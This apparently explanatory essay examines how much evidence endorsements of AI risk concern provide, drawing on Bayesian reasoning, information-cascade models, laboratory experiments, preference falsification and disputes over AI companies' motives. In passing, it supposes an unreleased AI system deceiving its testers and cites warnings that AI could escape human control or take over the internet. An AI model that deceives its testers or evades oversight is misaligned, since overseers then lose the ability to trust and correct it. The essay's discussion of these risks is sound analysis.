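Suppose a listener gives even odds that a proof is sound. A mathematician who checks a sound proof always approves it, and one who checks a flawed proof misses the flaw 20% of the time. A single approval multiplies the odds by 1/0.2, or 5, which raises the probability that the proof is sound to 83%. If ten mathematicians each check the proof alone and all approve it, their approvals together multiply the odds by 5^10, or nearly ten million. Each approval adds evidence even though the mathematicians all read the same argument, because each could have caught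 a mistake that the others missed.

Ten other people have heard that one mathematician approved the proof. If the listener already knows about that approval, their reports change nothing. Otherwise, the reports can convince the listener that somebody checked the proof, but the odds still stop at 5 to 1. (If each had heard about a different mathematician, and the listener had not yet counted any of those checks, the ten reports could be worth as much as ten checks.)

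Real checkers have similar training, so some errors will escape all of them. Suppose one flawed proof in ten contains an error that no checker will see, for example because it relies on an earlier theorem that everybody wrongly accepts. Each checker still misses any other flaw 20% of the time. The table gives the probability that the proof is sound when every checker approves it.

| People who approve | Each checks separately | Each checks, with a shared blind spot | All repeat one separate check |
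|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| 2 | 96% | 88% | 83% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% | 83% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 91% | 83% |

If the checkers share a blind spot, the odds never exceed 10 to 1, and the first three checkers provide nearly all of the gain. After that, one person from outside the field who might notice the bad theorem adds more evidence than another dozen people from inside it.

Most real groups are more complicated than any of these columns, because their members share teachers and schools of thought to different degrees. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, a 2022 paper in *Synthese*, estimates how much such ties can reduce a majority's accuracy. Its example is a survey in which 75% of 931 philosophers favoured scientific realism, roughly the view that successful scientific theories describe the world truly. The calculation assumes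 that the shared evidence points the right way 85% of the time and that each philosopher reads it correctly 78.5% of the time, so each philosopher is right 70% of the time. If shared evidence is the only connection between the philosophers, the majority is right almost 85% of the time.

Further ties between members lower that figure. If the average correlation is below 0.1 and members read the evidence correctly between 78% and 90% of the time, a large group's majority does at least 5% better than a typical member, even in the worst case. Above a correlation of about 0.15, the guaranteed advantage is at most 3%, though the actual advantage may be larger. A survey could estimate the correlation by asking the same people many questions, but it can't measure how often they are right about questions that nobody has settled. The paper therefore gives conditions under which a majority deserves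 weight, but leaves open whether philosophers meet them.

### Who checked the argument about AI?

Unlike a sound proof, a sound argument for AI risk concern only makes its conclusion more probable. Roughly, the argument is that developers may build systems far more capable than people, that these systems may pursue goals nobody intended, and that people may then be unable to stop them. A careful reader can check whether the steps follow, but the premises are about systems that don't exist yet.

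Suppose the risk has a 60% chance of being serious if the argument is sound and a 20% chance if it is not. A listener who thinks the argument is as likely to be sound as not starts at 40%. If ten checkers with the blind spot from the table endorse the argument, the listener's estimate rises to 56%. Checking alone can't raise it above 60%; that would take new evidence.

The published lists of signers give names and affiliations, so a reader has to find out elsewhere whether each endorser checked the arguments. Christiano's separate probabilities for different outcomes suggest that he worked through the question himself. Gowers also read the arguments but came away uncertain, and a count of endorsers leaves out his doubt. One anonymous signer of the 2023 pause letter hadn't read all of it, so that signature is poor evidence that the letter's reasoning holds up.

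Many of the clergy, politicians and celebrities who signed the 2025 statement were probably passing on a conclusion they had heard from people they trusted. By Coady's reasoning, their signatures are still some evidence for the warning, because they show that the scientists behind it seem credible to people who have listened to them. But the signatures can't make the warning more reliable than the scientists are.

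An engineer who watches an unreleased AI system deceive its testers adds evidence about the argument's premises that people can't get by reading the argument. If five colleagues describe the same test, their reports still amount to one observation, apart from any checks they made of the engineer's interpretation. An employee who has seen nothing unusual and signs a statement of concern because of the familiar arguments adds no more evidence than an outside reader persuaded by the same arguments.

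Endorsers who did assess the argument also differ in how easily they accept arguments. If someone would endorse a good argument 90% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time, their endorsement multiplies the odds that the argument is good by 1.5. If someone else would endorse a good one 50% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, their endorsement multiplies the odds by 5. That is stronger evidence than endorsements from three people like the first, even if those three judged separately. A reader could estimate these figures by looking at how the endorser has treated other alarming claims, particularly ones that turned out to be false.

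People who check an argument carefully can still all miss what it leaves out. In the early 2000s, several writers on AI expected a fast take-off, in which an AI would go from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that nobody should have been very confident of this at the time, because proponents had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower take-off. Someone who checked every written step in 2005 could have approved them all and missed this problem. Yudkowsky's own exception for evidence that the argument leaves out covers this case.

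### People who stayed because the argument persuaded them

Many of the people who know these arguments best work on AI safety because the arguments persuaded them. A skeptic can object that this makes them poor checks on the arguments. Suppose 1,000 capable people read the case for AI risk concern, which would convince 300 of them if it were sound and 100 if it had a serious flaw. Those who are convinced take up the subject, and the rest go back to other work. A survey of the field then finds that everyone in it endorses the argument, whether it is sound or flawed, so the result has a likelihood ratio of 1. The size of the field would be informative only to someone who also knew how many people had read the argument and were not convinced.

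One reply is that people who work in the field have years to find a flaw in its arguments. If half of those who accepted a flawed argument would notice the problem and say so within ten years, a researcher's continued acceptance after ten years doubles the odds that the argument is sound. But 50% may be too high, because someone whose salary, friends and sense of purpose depend on the argument may be much slower to see what is wrong with it. If only 10% would notice and speak up, continued acceptance multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

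The take-off debate gives the reply some support. According to the same forum post, a number of people became significantly more sympathetic to a slower take-off after writers published arguments for it. So some people in these circles do change their minds when somebody finds a gap in an argument. But people can accept a slower take-off without giving up AI risk concern or a career built on it, so the example is weaker evidence of whether they would abandon the central claim.

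Selection also affects the people who were not persuaded. Most of them left after a first reading and few have spent years testing the argument, so their absence from the field is weak evidence against it. The selection objection applies less to people such as Hinton and Bengio, who built their careers on neural networks long before they became known for warning about them. The argument didn't bring them into AI, and accepting it meant doubting the value of their own work. The objection applies most to people who entered the field through AI safety. For that group, the useful evidence would be a survey that also traced people who had left and asked whether they still believed the argument when they left.

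## How can careful people end up copying one another?

Some endorsers never test the argument because other people's endorsements already seem reason enough. Careful people can do this too. In 1992 economists working separately published two models in which people weigh their evidence correctly and care only about being right, yet still copy one another and can all be wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, give the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. No referee judges perfectly, so the earlier rejection is a sensible reason to lean towards rejecting it too. A third referee who hears of two rejections leans further, although the second rejection may have happened largely because of the first.

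### A hundred diners and two restaurants

The other model comes from *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), which illustrates it with 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is the better one. Each person also has a private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else can see. The signals are equally reliable and sometimes wrong. Each person can also see which restaurants earlier diners chose.

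Suppose that 99 of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner infers that the first had a signal for A, which cancels her own signal for B. That leaves her with the initial 51% chance that A is better, so she goes to A too. She would have done so whatever her signal was, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same reasoning applies to everyone after that, and all 100 people eat at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

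If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have gone to B, and so would everybody after. Joining the crowd was the better choice for her, but it left the people behind her worse off. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

### When signals are right two times in three

Economists call this an information cascade, a sequence in which people rationally follow earlier choices and their own choices stop revealing their private information. The simplest version to calculate comes from *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research that followed the 1992 papers. In this version, a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and people say in turn whether they accept it. Each person has a private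 signal about the claim that is right with probability 2/3, and the signals are independent given the truth. A signal for the claim therefore doubles its odds, and a signal against halves them. Anyone who finds the odds even follows their own signal.

Ruth speaks first and has only her signal to go on, so her answer reveals it. Suppose she accepts the claim, which puts the odds at 2 to 1 in its favour. If Sam's signal also favours the claim, he reaches 4 to 1 and accepts. If his signal is against it, he reaches 1 to 1, follows his signal and rejects. His answer therefore reveals his signal too.

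If Ruth and Sam both accept, Tess begins at 4 to 1. A signal against the claim would only bring her down to 2 to 1, so she accepts whatever her signal is. Her answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, like Carla's phone call about the snow. Everyone after Tess also begins at 4 to 1 and accepts for the same reason. If Ruth and Sam disagree, their signals cancel, and Tess starts where Ruth did. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one side leads by two answers.

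Ruth and Sam are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. In the remaining cases they disagree and the process starts again. For signals that are right with probability p, the chance that a cascade settles on the right answer is

p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

which is 4/5 here. One cascade in five is wrong, however many people join it. A thousand followers are worth two net signals, and a listener who knows how they came to agree should stay at 4 to 1. If the same thousand had all published their signals, the true answer would typically lead by about 333. Doubling the odds 333 times gives a number of about a hundred digits.

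| Each signal is right | A cascade is right | People who reveal their signal first, on average | Majority of 101 people judging separately is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 4.0 | 84% |
| 60% | 69% | 3.8 | 98% |
| 67% | 80% | 3.6 | Over 99.9% |
| 75% | 90% | 3.2 | Over 99.9% |

Following still pays for Tess, who would be right only 67% of the time if she relied on her own signal. The outcome depends on the order in which people speak. If the first two signals favour the claim and the next two oppose it, everybody accepts it; if the opposing pair comes first, everybody rejects it. (In the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a person facing a tie tosses a coin. Sam's agreement is then weaker evidence, and the cascade is wrong two times in seven.)

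### Why one piece of news can undo a thousand followers

A cascade looks solid from outside, but its members know it rests on very little evidence. Suppose a thousand people have accepted a claim, and somebody then publishes evidence against it that is exactly as reliable as one private signal. The odds that the claim is true fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next person whose private signal contradicts the claim reaches odds of 1:1 and follows that signal, so people's answers begin to reveal their evidence again. The published evidence would have had the same effect after three followers or three million.

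Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) suggest that something like this happened in a New Mexico village, where 84 growers began to hear of a hybrid seed corn in 1945. It yielded three times as much as the old seed, and 60% of the growers had adopted it by 1947. By 1949 only 3% were growing it, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The example fits the theory only loosely, since the growers learned from eating the corn themselves as well as from their neighbours.

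Because cascades are fragile, news can also rescue people from a wrong one. The same paper calculates the chance that the 1,000th person in a queue is in the correct cascade when each signal is right 75% of the time. The chance is 81% if no public evidence arrives, 86% if one public signal arrives on average over the queue, and 98% if ten do.

Even the suspicion that the facts have changed can be enough to make a crowd switch sides. In an example from the 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, there is a 10% chance that the right answer is picked again at random just before the 101st person chooses. The right answer changes only 5% of the time, but the crowd switches sides more than 9% of the time. AI systems change quickly, so people who formed their view of the danger in 2023 have good reason to suspect that the facts are different now.

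Agreement that people keep up for fear of penalties behaves differently, because it usually gets harder to leave as more people join.

### Leaders and dissenters

Real people differ in how good their evidence is, and a slightly better-informed person can make a group less accurate by speaking first. Suppose Ruth's signal is right 68% of the time and everyone else's 67%. Sam, who speaks second, defers to her even when his own signal disagrees, and so does everybody after him. The whole crowd is then right 68% of the time, compared with 80% when Ruth is no better informed than the rest. If she had spoken second, the others could have learned from the first person's signal as well as hers. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, and some modern courts do the same. Organisers who put their most eminent signers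 at the top of a statement use the opposite order.

A better-informed person who speaks later can break a cascade. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the popular answer, and someone everybody knows to be a sound reasoner gives the opposite answer. Her private evidence must have favoured her answer by at least 4 to 1, or she would have gone along. A listener should therefore lower the odds on the popular answer to even or below, so her one dissent outweighs the agreement of all the followers.

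Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that whether a long queue reaches the right answer depends on whether such dissent is possible. They call signals bounded if there is a limit to how strong any person's evidence can be, as in the example of Ruth and Sam. The queue can then settle on the wrong answer for good. If signals are unbounded, somebody eventually has evidence strong enough to overturn any mistake, and the queue ends up right. Bikhchandani and colleagues add in their 2021 review that this can take so long that nobody could tell the queue from one that has stopped learning.

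Where strong evidence is possible, a follower's agreement is also some evidence for the claim, because it shows that the follower had no strong evidence against it. Suppose that one person in 100 would have conclusive proof and say so if the claim were false, and that nobody would have such proof if it were true. Each follower then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1/0.99, and a thousand followers multiply them by about 23,000. If only one person in 100,000 would have the proof, a thousand followers multiply the odds by 1.01. The second case is probably closer to that of AI risk concern. Experts can have good reasons to doubt the danger, but it is hard to see what evidence anyone could have today that would conclusively rule it out.

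### Followers who count every copy

The people in these models all understand that others may be copying. Eyster and Rabin (2010) studied people who instead assume that each earlier speaker relied on private evidence alone. People in their model report exact beliefs, which ought to prevent cascades altogether. Someone can only give or withhold a signature, so a small piece of contrary evidence may not change their choice. The same evidence would slightly shift an exact probability, and later people could work out what the evidence was. They can therefore learn more from a p(doom) than from a signature, unless people round it to a familiar figure such as 10%.

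A simplified calculation shows how naive followers waste this advantage. Signals again double or halve the odds, and each person announces their odds after hearing everyone before them. The second person correctly combines two signals. The third treats the first two announcements as independent, although the second already includes the first signal, and so counts that signal twice. The fourth person counts it four times and the tenth counts it 256 times. If the first signal is wrong and the next nine are right, the tenth person ends up at even odds. If the first two are wrong and the next eight are right, the tenth person is almost certain of the wrong answer, although combining the ten signals correctly would give odds of 64 to 1 for the right one.

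Eyster and Rabin's crowds therefore grow more confident as more people join, whereas careful reasoners know that a long cascade rests on no more evidence than a short one. Such a crowd will also keep its view despite news that would break an ordinary cascade.

Overestimating how much people copy one another also leads to errors. Bohren (2016) varied the share of the crowd that people believe to be copying. People who greatly underestimate this share can become certain of a false answer, while those who greatly overestimate it dismiss even a large majority as followers, and their opinion swings back and forth forever. People whose estimate is roughly right eventually reach the truth, provided that some members of the crowd always judge alone. A reader who assumed that every endorser of AI risk concern was copying the first few would be making the mistake of overestimating.

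### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt published the first experimental demonstration of cascades in 1997. Subjects each saw a private draw from one of two urns and then took turns publicly guessing which urn it was, earning money for correct guesses. When the early guesses favoured one urn strongly enough to make following them rational, cascades formed in most rounds.

It is less clear whether the subjects followed because they had reasoned correctly. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) reports a further experiment that found little sign of such reasoning. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained the data much better. Professional experience doesn't prevent mistaken cascades. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) tested professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade, whose work depends on judging other people's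 moves, and some followed others into errors that their own signals contradicted.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010), which pooled 13 such experiments and compared each choice with the one that would have paid best on average. To earn the most, subjects should abandon their own signal once it is more likely wrong than right, but the average subject did so only when the odds against it were more than 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, subjects usually didn't, and in an earlier version of the study Weizsäcker calculated that they earned 53% of the possible amount, hardly more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

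Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a smaller bias in the same direction. Weizsäcker had estimated the signals' reliability from the draws that happened to occur, while the subjects had known the true figures. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied the true figures to a similar collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. The average subject gave up their own signal when it had a 61% chance of being wrong, compared with Weizsäcker's 68%. When following others was the better choice, subjects did so 60% of the time and earned 87% of the possible amount, compared with 93% when their own signal was the better guide.

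Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others* took Weizsäcker's result to mean that people neglect what others know. That is right for the person choosing, but each stubborn person also reveals a signal that a follower would have hidden. Suppose that everybody in the two-in-three example held out until the odds against their own signal were above 2 to 1, and that everybody knew this. A cascade would then need a lead of three. An average of seven people would reveal their signals before the cascade began, up from 3.6, and the cascade would be wrong one time in nine. If endorsers of AI risk concern are as stubborn as laboratory subjects, their agreement is better evidence than the pure theory suggests.

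In another experiment, however, people copied too much. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) had people choose in groups of four, with each group seeing the choices of earlier groups. Because the members of a group had all drawn on the same earlier choices, a correct reasoner would discount the repetition and sometimes choose the opposite of what most predecessors chose. Subjects rarely went against their predecessors in this way, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring them. People can evidently rely too much on their own signal when they choose one at a time, and still be misled by repetition when the copying is harder to see.

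### How well does a queue describe endorsers?

Some features of signed statements make cascades more likely than in the basic model. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011) studied a queue in which people see only how many have said yes, as on a published list, and don't know their own place in it. A cascade of refusals can't start there, because if people refused whenever they saw no signatures, the first person would refuse too and nobody would ever sign. A cascade of signing can start, and in a large population it almost certainly will, whether or not the claim is true. Real signers usually know roughly how long a statement has been open, so they can treat a short list on an old petition as a sign of refusals. This weakens the result in practice, but a cascade of signatures on an open petition is still weak evidence.

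Checking an argument also takes time, which can make a cascade start sooner. Suppose that Ruth has studied the claim and announced her view, and that Sam would need an evening to get his own signal. A contrary signal would at most bring him to a tie, so it can't raise his chance of being right. He therefore agrees with Ruth without studying the claim, and the next person does the same. A thousand endorsements would then rest on Ruth's evidence alone. Some of the people who signed the 2023 pause letter without agreeing with its text may have reasoned this way, trusting that others had studied it.

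People also choose when to speak. In a model by Zhang (1997), everyone has a reason to wait and see what others do, but the best-informed person gains the least from waiting and so speaks first. The others then follow at once. When many endorsements quickly follow an eminent person's, they can therefore all rest on that one person's evidence. They can also come from people who had already made up their minds and were waiting for someone else to speak, and the timing alone doesn't show which happened. The same problem arises with the laboratory staff who warned about AI in September 2026.

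In other respects, endorsers differ from the people in the queue. The first signers of the one-sentence statement signed before its launch, so the published list can't have persuaded them, though organisers may have told some of them who else had signed. Signers also have different goals, whereas everyone in the queue wants the same thing. Endorsers usually publish their reasons, which people in the 1992 models can't do.

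If everyone passed on all their evidence, cascades would not form, because later people could weigh it for themselves. But endorsers pass on only part of it. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their 2021 review that people often leave out some of their reasons, especially those they got from someone else, and that a wrong cascade can last forever when later people see only some of the earlier signals. Asking for the missing reasons helps only partly, because if that conversation takes even a little effort, people eventually do better by simply agreeing.

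Endorsers can also speak again, as Schneier did when he corrected the impression his signature had given. The closest laboratory test of this is *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 606 subjects, most of them in groups of eight. An urn held six red balls and four green ones, or the reverse. In each of 20 rounds, every member guessed which mix it held and then saw a new draw. Some groups saw all the members' draws. Others also saw everybody's earlier guesses, which would give a perfect reasoner no new information because the draws were already public.

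Even so, subjects who saw others' guesses were right about 5% more often. The gain came mostly when the two colours were nearly tied and the tally was hard to judge. When the tally was lopsided, subjects paid almost no attention to one another. Imitation seems to have corrected mistakes in reading evidence that everyone had, much as a second mathematician can catch an error in a proof. But seeing the guesses also raised the average size of the majority by about 10%, so agreement grew more than accuracy did.

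Agranov and colleagues also ran groups in which each member saw everyone's guesses but only their own draws. These subjects did better than people working alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four, although they had twice as many draws between them. Larger groups did do better when everyone could see all the draws.

People who published their reasons and have since revised their views in public are therefore closer to the groups with shared draws, and their agreement deserves more weight than a cascade would. Those who added a name to a list and never returned to the subject are closer to Tess. The way endorsers react to contrary news also helps somewhat to distinguish the two groups. Careful people who rely only on each other's signatures should waver after one respectable piece of evidence against the claim. If endorsers don't waver, they may have better evidence of their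 own, they may be mistaking copied opinions for independent ones, or they may be penalized for dissenting.

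## Why might people hide or overstate their concern?

Everyone in the queue models wants to give the right answer. Real endorsers also have employers, colleagues and reputations to think about, so voicing or rejecting a view can hurt them, whether or not the view is true.

### Going along without being convinced

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) studies managers who want the labour market to think they are capable. Such a manager may protect her career by copying another's investment and ignoring her own good evidence against it, so society loses that evidence.

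An expert can look more able by agreeing with an earlier speaker, even if she has seen proof that the speaker is wrong. In an invented case, able experts answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and poor ones 50%. The audience thinks a certain expert is equally likely to be either, and knows that the earlier speaker is right 80% of the time. It can't look up the answer, so it judges her by whether she agrees with the speaker. An able expert would agree 74% of the time and a poor one 50%, so agreeing raises the audience's estimate that she is able from 50% to 60%, and disagreeing lowers it to 34%. An audience that later learned the answer might reward her for dissenting, but that reward is a long way off for anyone who judges the risk of an AI catastrophe.

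Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required able managers to have more similar evidence than less able ones. In a published comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding in the model almost never requires that condition.

Dissenters can lose approval as well as a reputation for competence. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe a reputational cascade, in which people endorse what seems to be the dominant view to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately believe. The economist Timur Kuran calls the gap between private and public views preference falsification. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. People who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so a government that seems secure can lose its support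 after a small rise in visible opposition.

An availability cascade combines these motives with people's tendency to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples. When something vivid happens and people talk about it, the danger comes to mind more easily and seems more likely. More people then talk about the danger, some because they believe it is likely and some because they feel expected to say so.

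| Process | Why people go along | What they privately think | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Earlier speakers seem to know something | They accept the popular view | A little contrary evidence |
| Reputational cascade | Dissent would cost them approval or standing | They may reject it | Enough open dissent |
| Availability cascade | Both reasons, and the danger is easy to picture | Some accept it, some don't | Reliable figures on the risk, or open dissent |

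Skeptics of AI risk concern like this theory, but a worry can spread through an availability cascade and still be right. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, calls availability cascades the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. In *Availability Cascades*, he introduces them with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians frighten the public with imaginary hobgoblins. Kuran and Sunstein discuss scares over minor risks, such as the one over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. They also list the struggle for black civil rights among their examples and credit some campaigns with starting overdue debates.

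### One more speaker

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* defines a threshold sequence as a list of people in ascending order of the number of dissidents each would need to see before speaking out.

Suppose ten researchers at one laboratory all privately believe that AI is seriously dangerous. One would say so even if nobody else did. Two would speak only after two others had, and the remaining seven would wait for three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others respectively. Only the first researcher speaks, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so the count of endorsers stays at one.

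Then a visiting professor says the same thing. That makes two voices, so the two researchers who were waiting for two speak up, which makes four. The next two follow, and so on until all ten have spoken. One extra speaker has led nine others to speak, and nobody has changed their mind. If the first pair had been waiting for three voices, the visitor would have led nobody else to speak. Even an outsider who knew what all ten believed could not have predicted which would happen.

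The same thresholds can also lead people to overstate their concern. Suppose that nine of the ten privately think the danger is exaggerated, but that their colleagues look down on anyone who dismisses it. Each professes concern once enough others have. The visitor triggers the same sequence as before, and all ten end up professing concern, nine of them insincerely. An outsider would count ten endorsers here, though only one person is worried, and one in the silent laboratory, though everyone there is worried.

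Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences and suffer for it. That helps explain why they stop so quickly once honesty is safe. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) adds that a person's threshold for speaking out probably depends more on people in their own network than on strangers elsewhere. Ten outspoken people at an AI company may therefore lead nobody at a university to speak up. Kuran and Sunstein call a cascade that stays within one such group a local cascade.

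### What pressure does to the evidence

Suppose an expert has a 60% chance of being privately worried if the risk is serious and a 30% chance if it isn't. Where concern carries a stigma, a quarter of the worried experts say they are worried, and none of the others do. Where concern is fashionable, all the worried experts say they are worried, and so do half of the others. The table shows how much each response multiplies the odds that the risk is serious.

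| | An endorsement | No endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| Stigma | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| Fashion | 1.2 | 0.57 |

When concern about AI risk is stigmatized, an endorsement is strong evidence of concern because only worried people would give one. Silence is very weak evidence of a lack of concern, since worried people may also keep quiet. Where concern is fashionable, the reverse is true, because people who aren't worried may endorse it too. People who go against the prevailing pressure therefore provide the best evidence of what they believe, provided that nobody else is rewarding them for it. A dissenter who is selling a book or has a sympathetic donor, for example, may be under a different pressure.

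The raw count of endorsers is misleading in both cases. If the risk is serious but concern is stigmatized, 60 of 100 experts are worried but only about 15 say so publicly. If the risk isn't serious but concern is fashionable, 30 are worried but about 65 say they are.

### Which way has the pressure run?

The evidence about AI researchers is mostly testimony, much of it from people with a stake in the answer. It suggests that concern about AI risk carried a stigma in the early years. Scott Alexander recalled that around 2007, people associated it with internet crackpots. That gave researchers with a reputation to lose a reason to keep quiet.

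In October 2013, five people who took AI risk seriously met to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky works. MIRI (2014) published a summary and transcript. The participants disagreed about how hard it was to get others to take the risk seriously. Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety issues. Amodei pointed out that NASA took the risk from asteroids seriously. Yudkowsky replied that governments would find AI much harder to understand than asteroids.

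When the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement in 2023, it said it wanted to make concern about severe risks easier to voice, which suggests its organisers thought people were holding back. Money could also keep people quiet. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. The employee who told Tegmark in 2025 that they were afraid to sign was under similar pressure.

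People worried about AI risk were still being ridiculed in September 2026. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares AI safety researchers to imaginary drone experts who fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, ties the people asking for public trust on AI to a community that he says incubated abusive experiments and race science. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says that industry insiders and political groups were promoting attacks on people who warn about AI, but acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote the warnings.

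By then, voicing concern could also bring rewards. Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic that month and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. His posts drew more than 110 million views and a front-page story in the *Wall Street Journal*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, had already seen what he called a preference cascade, in which people were finally admitting that AI might well kill everyone. In *AI #185*, he wrote that Coxon had turned it into an avalanche. His description fits the first laboratory in the threshold model, where the speakers had believed it all along, but people rushing to join a popular cause would look much the same to an outside observer.

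Pressure to express concern is most plausible inside companies where most people are concerned. Hubinger said that most Anthropic employees agreed with Coxon. If so, an employee who doubted the danger would disagree with most of their colleagues, even if many strangers online agreed with them. This doesn't show that anyone gave in to pressure. Measuring its effect would require both private and public answers from the same people, and the accounts from these years include only one or the other.

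On this evidence, stigma probably kept the count of endorsers too low until at least 2023. By 2026, whether people felt pressure to hide or overstate their concern depended on where they worked and whose opinion they cared about.

### Do AI companies profit from alarm?

Critics attribute more specific motives to company executives, and Alexander's essay sorts their accusations into three kinds. Some say that the warnings are hype, meant to suggest that an AI able to kill everybody must also be clever enough to run a customer's business. Others say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most common accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for instance by arguing that a dangerous technology is safe only in the hands of a few large firms.

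Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, accuses executives of engineering "a slow-motion panic" weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. He argues that their companies have a motive because they are probably unprofitable and face cheaper Chinese competitors. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that concentrate the industry and make it less transparent. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls Amodei's proposals relatively toothless and sees no real sign that Anthropic is reining in its own development.

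If the charges are right, executives' warnings are like endorsements in the "fashion" row of the table, where people who aren't worried also speak up. Alexander replies that all three stories are clearly false, for three reasons.

Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. This is good evidence that the worry extends well beyond people who would profit from it. It doesn't show that academics are as worried as company researchers, because the figures combine the two groups. Company leaders may also have influenced the academics, since several had signed the extinction statement a year earlier.

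Alexander's individual cases vary in strength. He describes Hinton and Bengio as independent of the big companies, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left to warn the public. Alexander also points to former employees such as Kokotajlo and Coxon, who risked or gave up large sums, which is strong evidence that they mean what they say. But people who resign in order to warn others are the worried ones, so their cases show little about how common the worry is among those who stayed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, fits the hype theory poorly, since he runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

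**Company leaders voiced the same concern before they had companies.** The meeting in 2013 is Alexander's best evidence. Amodei was then a biophysics postdoc at Stanford, with no AI company to promote. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. According to a *New Yorker* report that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. At that point, at least, concern about AI risk conflicted with the commercial motive.

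Sam Altman's record supports the reply less well. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to the technology newsletter Platformer.

Alexander overstates the case when he writes that the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. In MIRI's transcript, Amodei doubts the danger for much of the conversation. When Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people smile and then fills the world with smiling faces, Amodei thought such an AI would be strangely designed. He suggested many dangerous systems would fail first because they misunderstood the world. He also thought it should not be too hard to inspect a question-answering system's plans. By September 2026 he was warning that within six to 12 months AI models might be able to take over the entire internet.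 AI improved a great deal in those 13 years, so new evidence could explain the change. But an early interest in the problem can't rule out later exaggeration. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an essay on Schneier's website, argues that market incentives co-opted founders who had promised to put humanity first.

The transcript also shows how closely connected some early endorsers were. MIRI introduced Amodei, Karnofsky and the third guest, Jacob Steinhardt, then a computer science graduate student, as members of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Karnofsky proposed persuading people in Steinhardt's field that the danger was real. So the meeting is evidence that Amodei's concern did not begin for commercial reasons, but it is also a reason not to count him and Yudkowsky as two people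 who discovered the danger separately. Still, Amodei disputed several steps of the argument and took the problem seriously anyway, which by Goldman's test adds more evidence than accepting the argument whole.

**The plots would defeat themselves.** Alexander writes that such plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". This argument is strongest against the claim that the warnings are meant to distract. Stoller and Legum responded to the warnings by examining the companies more closely, and in the week Coxon resigned, two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright.

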